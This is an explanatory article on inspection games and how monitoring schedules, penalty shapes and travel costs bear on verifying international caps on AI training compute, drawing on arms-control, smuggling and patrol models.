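# Inspection games and AI compute caps: do travel costs and the size of a violation change the best monitoring schedule?

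## Compute caps and the basic inspection game

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a conflict between an inspector with limited resources and a party that has agreed to a rule but would gain by secretly breaking it. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) traces the subject to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted ways to monitor their arms control agreements. Researchers have since applied inspection games to tax audits, environmental rules, customs patrols and policing.

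Limits on the computing power that goes into AI models would create a new case of the same conflict. Inspectors would have to choose among many data centers, and a developer could exceed the limit by a little or by a lot. Border patrols face a similar problem, since a patroller has travel costs between crossings and a smuggler decides how much to carry. Whether a good border patrol schedule would also suit AI inspectors depends on what the limit covers and what each side stands to gain or lose.

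### Training compute and covert runs

Compute here means the amount of calculation a developer uses to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. During training, many specialized chips process data for weeks or months while software adjusts the model's numerical weights. Total compute is roughly the number of chips times the speed each one sustains times the duration. A thousand chips that each sustain 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 90 days perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

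A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the compute used by a single training run or by a developer as a whole. Caps are proposed partly because compute is linked to capability, and partly because it is easier to observe than the other ingredients of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, unlike data and algorithms. Large data centers are hard to hide, a government can deny chips to a buyer, and an auditor with the right records can count operations. The supply chain is also narrow. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

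Lawmakers have tended to use compute figures to trigger scrutiny, which is milder than a cap. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of California's Senate Bill 1047, which defined frontier models by a compute threshold. The legislature approved the bill, but the governor vetoed it. A developer may cross that kind of threshold if it accepts the duties that follow, whereas crossing a cap is itself a violation.

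A covert training run is a run above the cap that the developer hides from the inspector or declares as something else. The developer might train at a site the inspector does not know about, or train in a declared data center and report the work as inference (using finished models to answer requests).

### The MIRI draft agreement and Plan A

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, has proposed a compute cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model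 from early 2025 that Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones, and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in any place outside monitored facilities. (The H100 is an Nvidia data center chip; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.) An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and half that is a reasonable working rate. At that rate, sixteen of them would pass 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10²⁴. To complete 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, a developer would need roughly 260 chips. That is sixteen times the permitted cluster but still a small installation, so there could be many places worth inspecting.

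Scher and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their draft treaty. Historically, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that pace continued, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. A fixed cap therefore loosens over time, so the draft also restricts research into better algorithms. Methods for finding covert violations don't help against a state that breaks the agreement openly. In that case, the coalition would rely on sanctions and, ultimately, on disrupting the project. The political will for such a treaty was also missing when MIRI published the draft. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) nonetheless treats the race as a coordination problem, in which no party benefits from building machines that go rogue.

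Plan A takes a different approach. It is the recommendation in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters, released in July 2026 to describe how governments should delay superintelligence until 2040. According to an outside reader's *Executive summary*, countries would declare their compute and all new training would stop for a time. After long negotiations, training would resume under joint rules that require frontier companies to publish their algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains that for verification, the two governments would move nearly all AI chips to licensed data centers that each may audit, and would raise a common ceiling on capabilities together. Plan A also caps quantity, but the cap applies to production. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review, quotes a limit of fourfold growth a year and a US cap of 5 billion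 H100-equivalents in 2032. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of an interview about the plan, add that each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified. Different bodies could therefore inspect and punish.

Covert projects are a known gap in Plan A too. According to Astral Codex Ten, the planners think searchers could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country which hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems speed up AI research. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a separate risk from declared chips. Software progress would pause while compute kept growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. A country that then broke the deal might have superintelligence within a week, so detection that took several days could come too late. An inspector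 under Plan A therefore needs to consider how quickly a violation would be detected, as well as how likely detection is.

### Two meanings of "graded"

The MIRI draft sets several thresholds, with heavier duties above each one. Violations of a single threshold also vary in size, because a developer can exceed it by any amount. Runs of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP both fall in the draft's prohibited tier, but they are unlikely to be equally dangerous.

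The term "graded cap" is most useful for a limit that can be exceeded by different amounts, so that duties or penalties can rise with the excess. If L is the cap, H is the largest run the developer could hide, and x is the compute it uses, the excess is a = (x − L)/(H − L). This runs from 0 for full compliance to 1 for the largest run the developer could hide. For example, if the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and the developer could hide a run of up to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP has an excess of 0.25.

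Limits on a company's total compute have the same property. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) tentatively proposes that companies use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5% for improving their models. A company could break this rule slightly, by using 6% for improvement, or by a lot, by using 40%.

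### The two-by-two game

The simplest inspection game leaves out the size of the violation. One developer decides whether to violate the cap or comply, one inspector decides whether to inspect the developer's only site, and each chooses without seeing the other's choice. A violation gains the developer g. If an inspection detects it, the developer also suffers a penalty p, which is larger than g. Each inspection reduces the inspector's payoff by k, and an undetected violation reduces it by r, which is larger than k.

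These payoffs follow Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, except that they treat r as a reward for a catch rather than a loss from a miss. This does not affect the comparison between inspecting and staying away, so the solution is the same. Each table cell gives the developer's payoff first, with values for g = 20, p = 100, k = 1 and r = 10 in parentheses.

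| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Violate** | g − p, −k (−80, −1) | g, −r (20, −10) |
| **Comply** | 0, −k (0, −1) | 0, 0 |

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. The early arms control games of Dresher and Maschler, in which an inspector spreads a few visits over many periods, were zero-sum. The game in the table is not zero-sum, because both sides lose when an inspector catches a violation, and both would be content with compliance and no inspections.

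But that outcome is unstable. If the inspector never inspects, the developer does best to violate. If the developer always violates, the inspector does best to inspect every time, and the developer then prefers to comply. Once the developer complies, the inspector can save k by not inspecting, and the cycle starts again. So no pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities.

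To find it, let π be the probability of an inspection and v the probability of a violation. Compliance gives the developer 0, and violation gives

π(g − p) + (1 − π)g = g − πp.

The developer would always violate if this were positive and never violate if it were negative, so randomizing requires π = g/p. The inspector loses k by inspecting, whatever the developer does, and loses vr on average by staying away. The inspector is willing to randomize only if these losses are equal, which gives v = k/r. With the figures above, the developer violates in one period out of ten and the inspector visits in one period out of five, so four violations in five go undetected.

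Inspections can miss violations, so Kolokoltsov and colleagues include a probability λ that an inspection detects an existing violation. In the example, the equilibrium rates become g/(λp) for inspection and k/(λr) for violation. If inspections detect half of violations, both rates double, to 0.4 and 0.2. If λp is smaller than g, even constant inspection will not deter the developer.

### The penalty paradox

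If the parties to a compute agreement double the penalty p from 100 to 200, the equilibrium inspection rate g/p falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The violation rate k/r stays at 0.1 because it does not depend on p. With fewer inspections, the share of violations that escape detection rises from 80% to 90%.

This happens because each side adjusts to the other. A heavier penalty at first makes violation unattractive. The inspector then has less to find and inspects less often, until the lower risk of a visit exactly offsets the heavier penalty. In general, each side's payoffs determine how the other side behaves. The political scientist George Tsebelis applied this reasoning to crime in 1989. Ishikawa and Fontanari recount that he was criticizing the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", which treats the chance of getting caught as fixed when another player actually decides it.

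The result depends on whether the penalty benefits or hurts the inspector. In the game of Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector keeps the fine, so a higher fine makes inspection more rewarding and lowers the violation rate. Parties to an AI treaty would more likely face the opposite situation, because sanctions usually hurt the state that imposes them. A heavier penalty could then make violations more common. In the example, if imposing sanctions reduced the benefit of catching a violation from 10 to 5, the violation rate would double to 0.2.

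### Inspector leadership

The equilibrium above assumes that both players choose at the same time. An inspector could instead commit to a randomized schedule and announce it before the developer chooses, which game theorists call Stackelberg leadership. If the inspector in the example commits to a rate slightly above 0.2, violation has a negative expected payoff, so the developer complies in every period. The inspector's average loss drops from 1 to about 0.2, which is the cost of the visits. Raising the penalty now also helps the inspector. At p = 200, a rate slightly above 0.1 is enough to deter violation, which halves the cost of deterrence.

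Leadership works only if the developer believes that the inspector will keep its commitment. When the developer complies, every visit finds nothing, so the inspector can save k by secretly skipping one. The commitment therefore needs some support, such as a protected budget or a random draw that both sides can check. Leadership is also sensitive to errors in the inspector's estimate of what the developer gains from a violation. Suppose the inspector assumes a gain of 20 and inspects at a rate of 0.21. If the true gain is 25, the necessary rate is 0.25, and the developer will violate every time. The value of extra training compute is hard for an outsider to estimate, so a sensible inspector would want to set the rate well above its estimate of the minimum.

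### Players who imitate

Ishikawa and Fontanari address the paradox by dropping the assumption that the players calculate. In their main simulations, 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors play in random pairs. A player who sees a more successful peer may copy that peer's behavior, and the probability of copying grows with the difference in payoffs. If the populations were infinite, the two rates would circle forever around k/r and g/p, and their long-run averages would equal the equilibrium values, so the paradox would remain. In a finite population, chance eventually leads all members of each group to behave alike.

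In 100,000 simulations for each setting, violations nearly always died out when the penalty was either very large or barely above the gain from violating. They were most likely to take over at penalties in between. When inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, p and g again have no effect, and the outcome depends on the initial rate of violations. If that rate is below k/r, inspectors find too few violations to justify their costs and stop inspecting, after which everyone violates. If it is above k/r, inspection spreads and violations disappear.

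This gives penalties an effect, but the mechanism fits AI developers poorly. There are few frontier developers, and they would probably weigh their options before copying a competitor. Nobody in the simulation tries a behavior that has vanished from the population, so full compliance without inspections is permanent there, even though a single developer who tried violating the cap would profit. The heavy-penalty result also depends heavily on a modeling choice. Ishikawa and Fontanari divide all payoff differences, on both sides, by the largest one, so an enormous penalty for citizens slows the inspectors' learning. For a compute agreement, inspector leadership looks like the more useful answer to the paradox.

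### What the basic game leaves out

Under either answer, the developer can only violate or comply, so a run slightly over the cap and a run fifty times over it bring the same gain g and risk the same penalty p. In a model of a graded cap, the gain must depend on the excess a, and a penalty function C(a) must replace the single number p. The game also has only one site, so an inspection costs k wherever the inspector was in the previous period. With several data centers, each switch between them adds a movement cost m, and two schedules that visit every site equally often can require very different amounts of travel.

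## When the violator chooses how much to violate

Later models extended the two-by-two game to several periods and then to violations of different sizes. None of the models discussed here includes travel between sites, so they isolate the effects of timing and violation size.

### Few visits, many periods

Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods or events. Under a nuclear test ban, the events could be seismic tremors, each of which might be an earthquake or a secret explosion. In the simplest version, the violator wants to break the rule once and can count the inspector's visits. An inspection catches a violation only if both happen in the same period.

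Suppose there are two periods and one inspection. The inspector gains 1 for catching a violation and loses 1 for missing one, and the violator's payoffs are the reverse. If the inspector uses the visit in the first period, a violator who has waited can safely violate in the second. If the inspector saves the visit, the violator knows it is coming and complies. Let π be the probability of a visit in the first period. An immediate violation gives the inspector π − (1 − π) = 2π − 1 on average, while waiting gives −π. The violator is indifferent at π = 1/3, where the inspector loses 1/3 on average. The inspector does best to save the visit two times out of three, because it deters violations only until it is used.

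Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped the zero-sum assumption and let the inspector lead by announcing its schedule first. The other side has already promised to comply, so it can't respond by openly threatening to violate.

In the two-period example, suppose the inspector now loses 1/2 when a violation is caught, and the violator still loses 1. Without commitment, the violator violates in the first period two times out of three, and the inspector loses 2/3 on average. If the inspector commits to the same visit probability of 1/3, or slightly more, the violator waits and the inspector's average loss falls to 1/3. The remaining loss arises because one time in three the inspector uses the visit in the first period, and the violator then breaks the rule in the second.

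In the one-period game, leadership stopped violations altogether. Here the inspections can run out, and the violator can see when they have. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, suggests that a treaty could instead fix an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomizing device. In the example, the inspector could toss a coin weighted slightly towards a visit before each period. A violation would then have a negative expected payoff in both periods, and the inspector would still make about one visit on average. But the inspectorate would need enough staff for two visits, because both tosses would call for a visit about a quarter of the time.

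### Violations of unequal value

Dresher's violator acts either once or as often as possible, and every success is worth the same. In von Stengel's game, the violator plans several violations, each with its own reward. His example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, where the largest reward comes when the thief has enough for a bomb. A covert training run split into stages could have similar rewards if an unfinished model were worth much less than a finished one.

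Let n be the number of periods left, k the number of inspections left (in the basic game, k was the cost of a visit, but visits are free here), and j the number of violations still planned. The next success is worth r_j. If the inspector catches a violation, the game ends and the violator pays b·r_j, a penalty proportional to the reward at stake, but keeps the rewards of earlier successes. Writing v(n, k, j) for the inspector's expected payoff under best play, the first period is a two-by-two game with these payoffs to the inspector:

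| | Comply now | Violate now |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | v(n−1, k−1, j) | b·r_j |
| **Do not inspect** | v(n−1, k, j) | v(n−1, k, j−1) − r_j |

The game is recursive: three of the four cells lead to a shorter version of it. One can therefore solve the shortest games first and work upwards. Von Stengel found an explicit formula for the visit probability:

π = s(n−1, k−1) / s(n, k), where s(n, k) is the sum of C(n, i)·bᵏ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to k,

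and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. With six periods, two inspections and b = 1, s(6, 2) = 1 + 6 + 15 = 22 and s(5, 1) = 1 + 5 = 6, so the inspector visits in the first period with probability 6/22, or about 0.27.

This formula doesn't include the rewards or the number of planned violations. If the violator plans three violations worth 1 each, the inspector loses 0.86 on average. If the third is worth 10 instead, the loss rises to 2.09, but the best schedule stays the same.

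In the two-period game with one inspection, the inspector's best probability of visiting in the first period, π, does not depend on the violator's reward if the penalty is proportional to that reward. Suppose the next violation is worth r and the penalty is br. A violation in the first period then gives the inspector πbr − (1 − π)r on average, and waiting gives −πr. The inspector chooses π to make these equal, so r cancels and π = 1/(2 + b). With a fixed penalty f, the condition becomes π = r/(2r + f). If f = 1, the inspector should visit with probability 0.33 when the next violation is worth 1, and 0.48 when it is worth 10. To choose between these rates, the inspector would have to know how many violations had already succeeded.

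An inspector usually can't know about past violations, because a successful violation happens in a period without a visit. Von Stengel proves that, under his assumptions, the best schedule is independent of past violations if and only if the penalty is proportional to the reward, though for longer games he gives only the algebra and no intuitive explanation. By this result, if a compute agreement had one flat penalty for every breach, the best schedule would depend on how far a covert project had progressed, which is what the inspector is trying to find out.

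Leadership works as it does in Maschler's game. The inspector commits to the same probabilities, and the violator complies until inspections run out, then violates in every period until the plan is complete.

### How much to send at once

Von Stengel's violator chooses when and how often to act, but the size of each violation is fixed in advance. For decades, nearly all smuggling models had the same limitation, letting the smuggler choose only whether to ship. Thomas and Nisgav adapted the arms control game to customs patrols in 1976, and later authors allowed for repeated attempts and for patrols that meet a smuggler without capturing him. *An Inspection Game with Smuggler's Decision on the Amount of Contraband* (Hohzaki, 2011) added the choice of how much to ship.

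The state of Hohzaki's game consists of three numbers: n days left, k patrols left and x units of contraband in stock. Each day, the patroller decides whether to patrol while the smuggler chooses a whole number of units y, from 0 to x. Without a patrol, the shipment always gets through. If a patrol meets a shipment, the patroller captures the smuggler with probability q₁(y), and the shipment succeeds with probability q₂(y). Otherwise the smuggler escapes but loses the cargo. Each delivered unit is worth 1 to the smuggler and costs the patroller 1. A capture is worth α to the patroller, costs the smuggler the same amount and ends the game. The patroller's payoffs on a given day are:

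| | Ship y units | Ship nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Patrol** | αq₁(y) − y·q₂(y) + (1 − q₁(y))·v(n−1, k−1, x−y) | v(n−1, k−1, x) |
| **No patrol** | −y + v(n−1, k, x−y) | v(n−1, k, x) |

The full game has one "ship" column for each quantity from 1 to x. The value is zero when no days or no stock remain, and −x when the patroller has no patrols left, because the smuggler can then deliver everything. A computer can solve the game one day at a time from these starting values.

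Hohzaki's main theorem concerns constant probabilities, where a patrol captures any shipment with probability p₁ and any shipment gets past it with probability p₂. The smuggler's best strategy then uses only two options, shipping everything or shipping nothing, rather than dividing the stock to spread the risk.

To prove this, Hohzaki first supposes that the smuggler has only those two options, which gives a two-by-two game with an explicit solution. He then checks whether a partial shipment could do better. For any shipment, the patroller's expected payoff is a straight line in the patrol probability π. The line for a full shipment rises with π, while the line for waiting falls because patrolling on a day without a shipment wastes a patrol, and the two cross at the equilibrium. A partial shipment would help the smuggler only if its line passed below that crossing, and Hohzaki proves an inequality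 that rules this out for any number of days, patrols and units.

Hohzaki's first numerical example has α = 2, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3. With six days, two patrols and three units, the patroller patrols on the first day with probability 0.327 and the smuggler ships all three units with probability 0.162. The last column of this table applies that patrol probability to his payoffs.

| Shipment today | Patroller's payoff with a patrol | Patroller's payoff without a patrol | Smuggler's expected gain |
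|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 0.30 | −3.00 | 1.92 |
| 2 units | 0.33 | −2.39 | 1.50 |
| 1 unit | 0.29 | −2.03 | 1.27 |
| Nothing | −2.35 | −1.71 | 1.92 |

Partial shipments do clearly worse than sending the whole cargo at once. A patrol that meets the smuggler is as likely to capture him with one unit as with three, and the penalty is the same. Capture also ends the game, so he loses the chance to ship the rest. A smuggler who splits the cargo therefore runs the same risk several times for the same total reward.

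The size of the stock has little effect on the schedule. With six days and two patrols, the patrol probability rises from 0.28 for a stock of one unit to 0.33 for three, and stays at k/n = 1/3 for larger stocks. But the patroller's expected loss grows from 0.47 for one unit to 3.43 for five.

Stock size matters much more for deterrence. When a patrol meets a full shipment of x units, the smuggler expects to gain p₂x and to lose αp₁. In the example, the expected gain and loss are equal at four units. If the patroller has enough patrols for every day, a patrol probability of 0.53 deters a smuggler with one unit, and 0.91 deters a smuggler with three. With five units, even a patrol probability of 1 does not deter the smuggler, who still expects a net gain of 5 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.3. A fixed penalty can therefore deter small violations but leave the largest ones profitable.

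Hohzaki (2006), *A Compulsory Smuggling Model of Inspection Game Taking Account of Fulfillment Probabilities*, models a smuggler who must make a set number of shipments, perhaps for financial reasons. With one compulsory shipment, the patrol probability is k/n and the smuggling probability is 1/n. Over six days, with two patrols and one unit, this smuggler expects to gain 0.37, while one who is free to abstain expects 0.47. In the 2011 game, both probabilities are the same as in the compulsory model when the smuggler has four or more units, because the stock is too valuable to abandon.

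### When larger shipments are easier to catch

Constant capture probabilities are unrealistic for many violations. For instance, an inspector who samples a few items from a large store is more likely to find a false one if there are many of them. In his second example, Hohzaki keeps α = 2 but lets the capture probability rise with the size of the shipment: 0.1 for one unit, 0.45 for two, 0.7 for three, 0.8 for four and 0.85 for five. Any shipment that escapes capture succeeds. He gives computed solutions for this case but no general theorem.

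The all-or-nothing result disappears. If the patroller can patrol every day, the smuggler does so well with single units that patrols can't stop them. With at least as many units as days, the smuggler ships one unit a day and abandons any surplus. When patrols are scarcer, the solution depends on how the stock compares with the number of days:

| Days, patrols, units | Constant capture: patrol probability | Constant capture: shipment | Rising capture: patrol probability | Rising capture: shipment |
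|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 3 | 0.48 | All 0.24, none 0.76 | 0.58 | One unit 0.61, none 0.39 |
| 4, 2, 4 | 0.50 | All 0.25, none 0.75 | 0.90 | One unit 0.81, none 0.19 |
| 4, 2, 5 | 0.50 | All 0.25, none 0.75 | 0.29 | One unit 0.97, two units 0.03 |
| 2, 1, 5 | 0.50 | All 0.50, none 0.50 | 0.39 | One unit 0.70, all five 0.30 |

The smuggler either ships one unit or waits when there are fewer units than days. If there are more units than days, shipping one a day would not clear the stock, so the smuggler sometimes ships a larger load. Larger loads are more common when there are few patrols.

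A single unit can also serve as a decoy. In the last row, the patroller has one patrol for two days. If it goes out on the first day and meets one unit, it has only a one in ten chance of making a capture. If it fails, the smuggler can deliver the other four units on the second day with no patrol to face.

The patrol probability now depends heavily on the stock. It falls from 0.90 to 0.29 when the smuggler has five units instead of four, so the patroller would have to know the stock to choose the right probability. Hohzaki's patroller does know it, through intelligence about shipments even on days without a patrol. By Hohzaki's figures, though, a patroller who confused the two cases on the first day and played well afterwards would lose only 0.05 to 0.10 more, since single units usually get through anyway.

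Violators don't always choose small violations when larger ones are more likely to be caught. With the same capture probabilities, a smuggler with five units and one day does best by shipping all five if the patrol probability is below about 0.71, and only one if it is above that. Shipping two, three or four is never best. The capture probability climbs steeply up to three units and then levels off, so a smuggler willing to risk shipping three might as well ship five.

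### The curvature of the expected penalty

For a developer under a compute cap, the same choice can be written in terms of the excess a. Let g(a) be the gain from the excess, λ(a) the probability that a visit detects it, and C(a) the loss if caught. The developer's expected payoff is

U(a) = g(a) − π·λ(a)·C(a).

Suppose first that the gain is proportional to the excess and that every visit detects a violation. The developer's choice then depends on how the penalty C(a) curves. The penalty is convex if each further step in the excess adds more to it than the last, and concave if each step adds less. If it is linear or concave, U(a) has no peak between the ends, so the developer does best by either complying fully or violating as much as possible. If it is convex, the penalty can start small and later overtake the gain, which makes a partial violation best.

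To compare the shapes, let the gain be 20a and let each penalty reach 100 at full excess. A visit probability of 0.2 is then just enough to cancel the gain from a full violation. The developer's best excess on either side of that point is:

| Penalty function C(a) | Best excess at π = 0.19 | Best excess at π = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for any breach | 1 | 0 |
| 100√a (concave) | 1 | 0 |
| 100a (linear) | 1 | 0 |
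| 100a² (convex) | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Under the first three penalties, if the visit probability is even slightly too low, the developer switches from full compliance to the largest possible violation. The convex penalty avoids that jump, but its slope is zero at the cap, so a small excess is barely penalized, and even a visit in every period would leave an excess of 0.1. If the inspector is confident of visiting often enough, a linear penalty is better because it deters all violations. A convex penalty is safer when the developer's gain is uncertain, as the value of extra training compute is likely to be.

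A treaty could also combine a fixed charge for any breach with the convex penalty. In the example, setting that charge slightly above 25 would deter every excess at π = 0.2. If visits then became less frequent, the developer would return to an excess of about one half rather than the maximum.

Katsikas, Kolokoltsov and Yang (2016), in *Evolutionary Inspection and Corruption Games*, found the same pattern in a large population, such as taxpayers. Each member chooses a level of illegal profit between zero and a maximum. A member who gets caught loses the profit and pays a fine that rises with it. Members tend to copy more successful peers, as in Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations. The inspector observes the current spread of violations and decides how much of a limited budget to spend.

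With a concave fine and a large enough budget, the population settles into a mixture of full compliance and maximum violation. With a convex fine, it settles on one level of violation or two neighboring levels. A linear fine determines only the average violation, which many mixtures of levels can produce. For example, if the fine is four times the profit, the probability of detection settles at 0.2, where every level of violation has the same expected payoff. If the budget is too small, everyone ends up violating as much as possible.

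Katsikas and colleagues conclude that an inspector can reach any average violation through the budget and the fine, but can't also choose how violations are distributed around that average. For compute caps, the distribution could matter more than the average. Suppose ten developers each exceed the cap by a tenth of the maximum excess. The total excess is the same as if one developer exceeded it by the maximum and nine complied, but only in the second case does anyone train a model at the largest scale. A concave fine would push developers towards the second case.

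Full compliance is never stable in this model, for the same reason as in the two-by-two game without leadership. The population results are approximate for finite groups, with an error inversely proportional to the number of members. The error is negligible for a million taxpayers but could be large for five frontier developers. The curvature argument does not depend on having a large population, because it applies to each developer's own choice.

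When detection also depends on the size of the violation, the expected penalty is λ(a)·C(a), the detection probability times the penalty. If both are proportional to the excess a, the expected penalty is proportional to a², which is convex. If the detection probability is proportional to the excess but the penalty is fixed, the expected penalty is linear and the best response is again all-or-nothing. A designer who looked only at the schedule of fines could therefore predict the wrong kind of violation.

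The gain may also be nonlinear. If most of the value comes at the end, as with the last theft of nuclear material, the developer has more reason to commit the largest possible violation. If each addition to a training run is worth less than the one before, a partial violation can be best even under a linear penalty. For example, with a gain of 20√a, a penalty of 100a and π = 0.2, the developer's best excess is a = 0.25.

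When the game is repeated, the violator has a reason to prefer fewer, larger violations, which counters the effect of a convex penalty. In Hohzaki's model, a smuggler who is caught loses the remaining stock, so each small shipment puts the rest at risk. A developer who would face permanent monitoring after a first offense would have a similar reason to prefer one large covert run to several small ones.

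### Inspection by degrees

Inspections can vary in intensity too. An inspector might read a developer's declarations, sample its logs or spend weeks in its data centers. Let π now stand for intensity, from 0 to 1, and suppose an inspection costs the inspector hπ². Complying costs the developer c(1 − a)², so the last steps towards full compliance are the most expensive. The developer also pays the inspector a fine of f·π·a, which grows with the intensity and the excess.

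Given the intensity, the developer's best excess is 1 − fπ/(2c). Given the excess, the inspector's best intensity is fa/(2h). When neither choice hits its limit, both conditions hold at

a = 4ch/(4ch + f²) and π = 2cf/(4ch + f²).

With c = h = 5 and f = 10, the excess and the intensity are both 0.5. Doubling f to 20 lowers the excess to 0.2 and the intensity to 0.4. Neither side has to randomize, because each increase in compliance or intensity costs more than the last, so both prefer a middle level. With linear costs hπ and c(1 − a), each side would choose an extreme unless the other's choice made it exactly indifferent. Both would be indifferent at π = c/f and a = h/f, which have the same form as the mixing probabilities in the two-by-two game.

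The two sides might not reach this balance by trial and error. Suppose in each period, both move a fixed fraction of the way towards their best reply to the other's last choice. With f = 10, they settle for any fraction below 1. With f = 20, they settle only if the fraction is below 0.4, and otherwise they swing between lax and strict inspection. A heavier fine makes each side's best reply more sensitive to the other's behavior, so quick reactions overshoot.

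An inspector with several parties to watch must also decide how to divide the effort, and the best division again depends on curvature. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, studied two inspected countries and a detection probability that rises with the resources spent on each. If the probability rises slowly at first and faster later, the inspector should choose one country at random and concentrate everything there. If it rises fastest at first, the inspector should spread the effort over both, with no randomness. For data centers, briefly checking the power bill might fit the second case, while a search for a run disguised as inference might find nothing until the search is nearly complete. The inspector would then have to pick sites at random and move between them.

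## What moving between sites does to a patrol schedule

An inspector who moves between sites can lose time, money or both. Travel time is the time between sites, when the inspector detects nothing. The movement cost m is the expense of each switch, such as a fare or the labor of setting up equipment again. A single team that flies for two days between data centers loses both time and money. An inspectorate with staff near every data center would lose almost no time when it replaced one active group with another, but each switch would still cost money.

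Some authors use "travel costs" for both the time an inspector loses between sites and the fare for the trip, but the two affect the violator differently. No site is watched while the inspector travels, so lost time helps the violator directly. A fare reduces only the inspector's payoff, so it helps the violator only if the inspector responds by moving less.

### Patrols on a ring and on a line

*Optimizing Randomized Patrols* (Alpern, Morton and Papadaki, 2009) presents a game built around travel time alone. A patroller guards a network of n sites and in each period either stays put or moves to a neighboring site. An attacker chooses a site and a starting time, and needs D consecutive periods there to succeed. The patroller wins by visiting the site during the attack. The value of the game is the probability of interception when both sides play optimally.

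The value is at least 1/n, because the patroller can pick a site at random and wait there. It is at most D/n, because the attacker can pick a site at random and the patroller can reach no more than D sites before the attack ends. If a closed tour visits every site once, as on a ring, a patroller who starts at a random point on the tour and keeps circling achieves D/n. Having to move one step at a time does not lower the value in this case, because the upper limit would still be D/n if there were direct routes between all the sites.

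*Patrolling a Border* (Papadaki, Alpern and colleagues, 2016) shows that walking back and forth along a line of sites leaves the ends exposed. The patroller passes each end only once per round trip, but passes the sites in between twice. With ten sites, a round trip takes 18 periods. If an attack lasts three periods and the patroller is equally likely to be at any point of the trip, the probability of interception is 6/18 near the middle, 5/18 next to an end and 3/18 at the end itself.

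Against such short attacks, the patroller does better to ignore most of the border. Suppose the patroller divides the ten sites into five neighboring pairs, picks one pair at random and alternates between its two sites. This intercepts every attack on that pair, so an attack at any site is intercepted with probability 1/5. The attacker can keep that probability from exceeding 1/4 by choosing at random among sites 1, 4, 7 and 10, since the patroller cannot reach two of them within three periods. When attacks last at least n − 1 periods, walking back and forth becomes optimal and the value is D/(2(n − 1)), capped at 1.

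| Attack duration, in periods | Interception probability, ring of ten sites | Interception probability, line of ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 18 | 1 | 1 |

Alpern and colleagues assume that an attack will happen, but note that their game can be part of a larger game about deterrence. In the basic inspection game example, the developer complies if the probability of being caught is above 0.2. Against three-period violations, a patrol on the ring of ten sites would catch the developer with a probability well above 0.2, while a patrol on the line would barely exceed 0.2, if at all. Longer violations are easier to deter, so the length of a covert training run matters as much as the distances between data centers.

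### How long to stay at each site

In the patrolling game, arriving at a site is enough to catch the attacker. Mellor, Glazebrook and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment*, consider attacks that the patroller must search for, such as a hidden listening device or malicious firmware. The attack does harm until the patroller finds it. While the patroller searches site i, detection occurs at a rate λᵢ per unit of time, so finding an attack takes 1/λᵢ of searching on average. (In the basic game, λ was the probability that a single inspection succeeds.)

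The patroller first chooses a schedule to minimize the expected time to detection at the worst-protected site. This is a form of inspector leadership, though the schedule is a fixed cycle. The attacker may know the cycle but is uncertain which stage it has reached.

If travel takes no time, the best policy is to divide effort among all sites continuously, in inverse proportion to their detection rates:

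rᵢ = (1/λᵢ) / (1/λ₁ + … + 1/λₙ),

where rᵢ is the share of effort at site i. For two sites with detection rates of 1 and 2, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and the expected time to detection is 1.5 at both. In general it is the sum of the 1/λᵢ.

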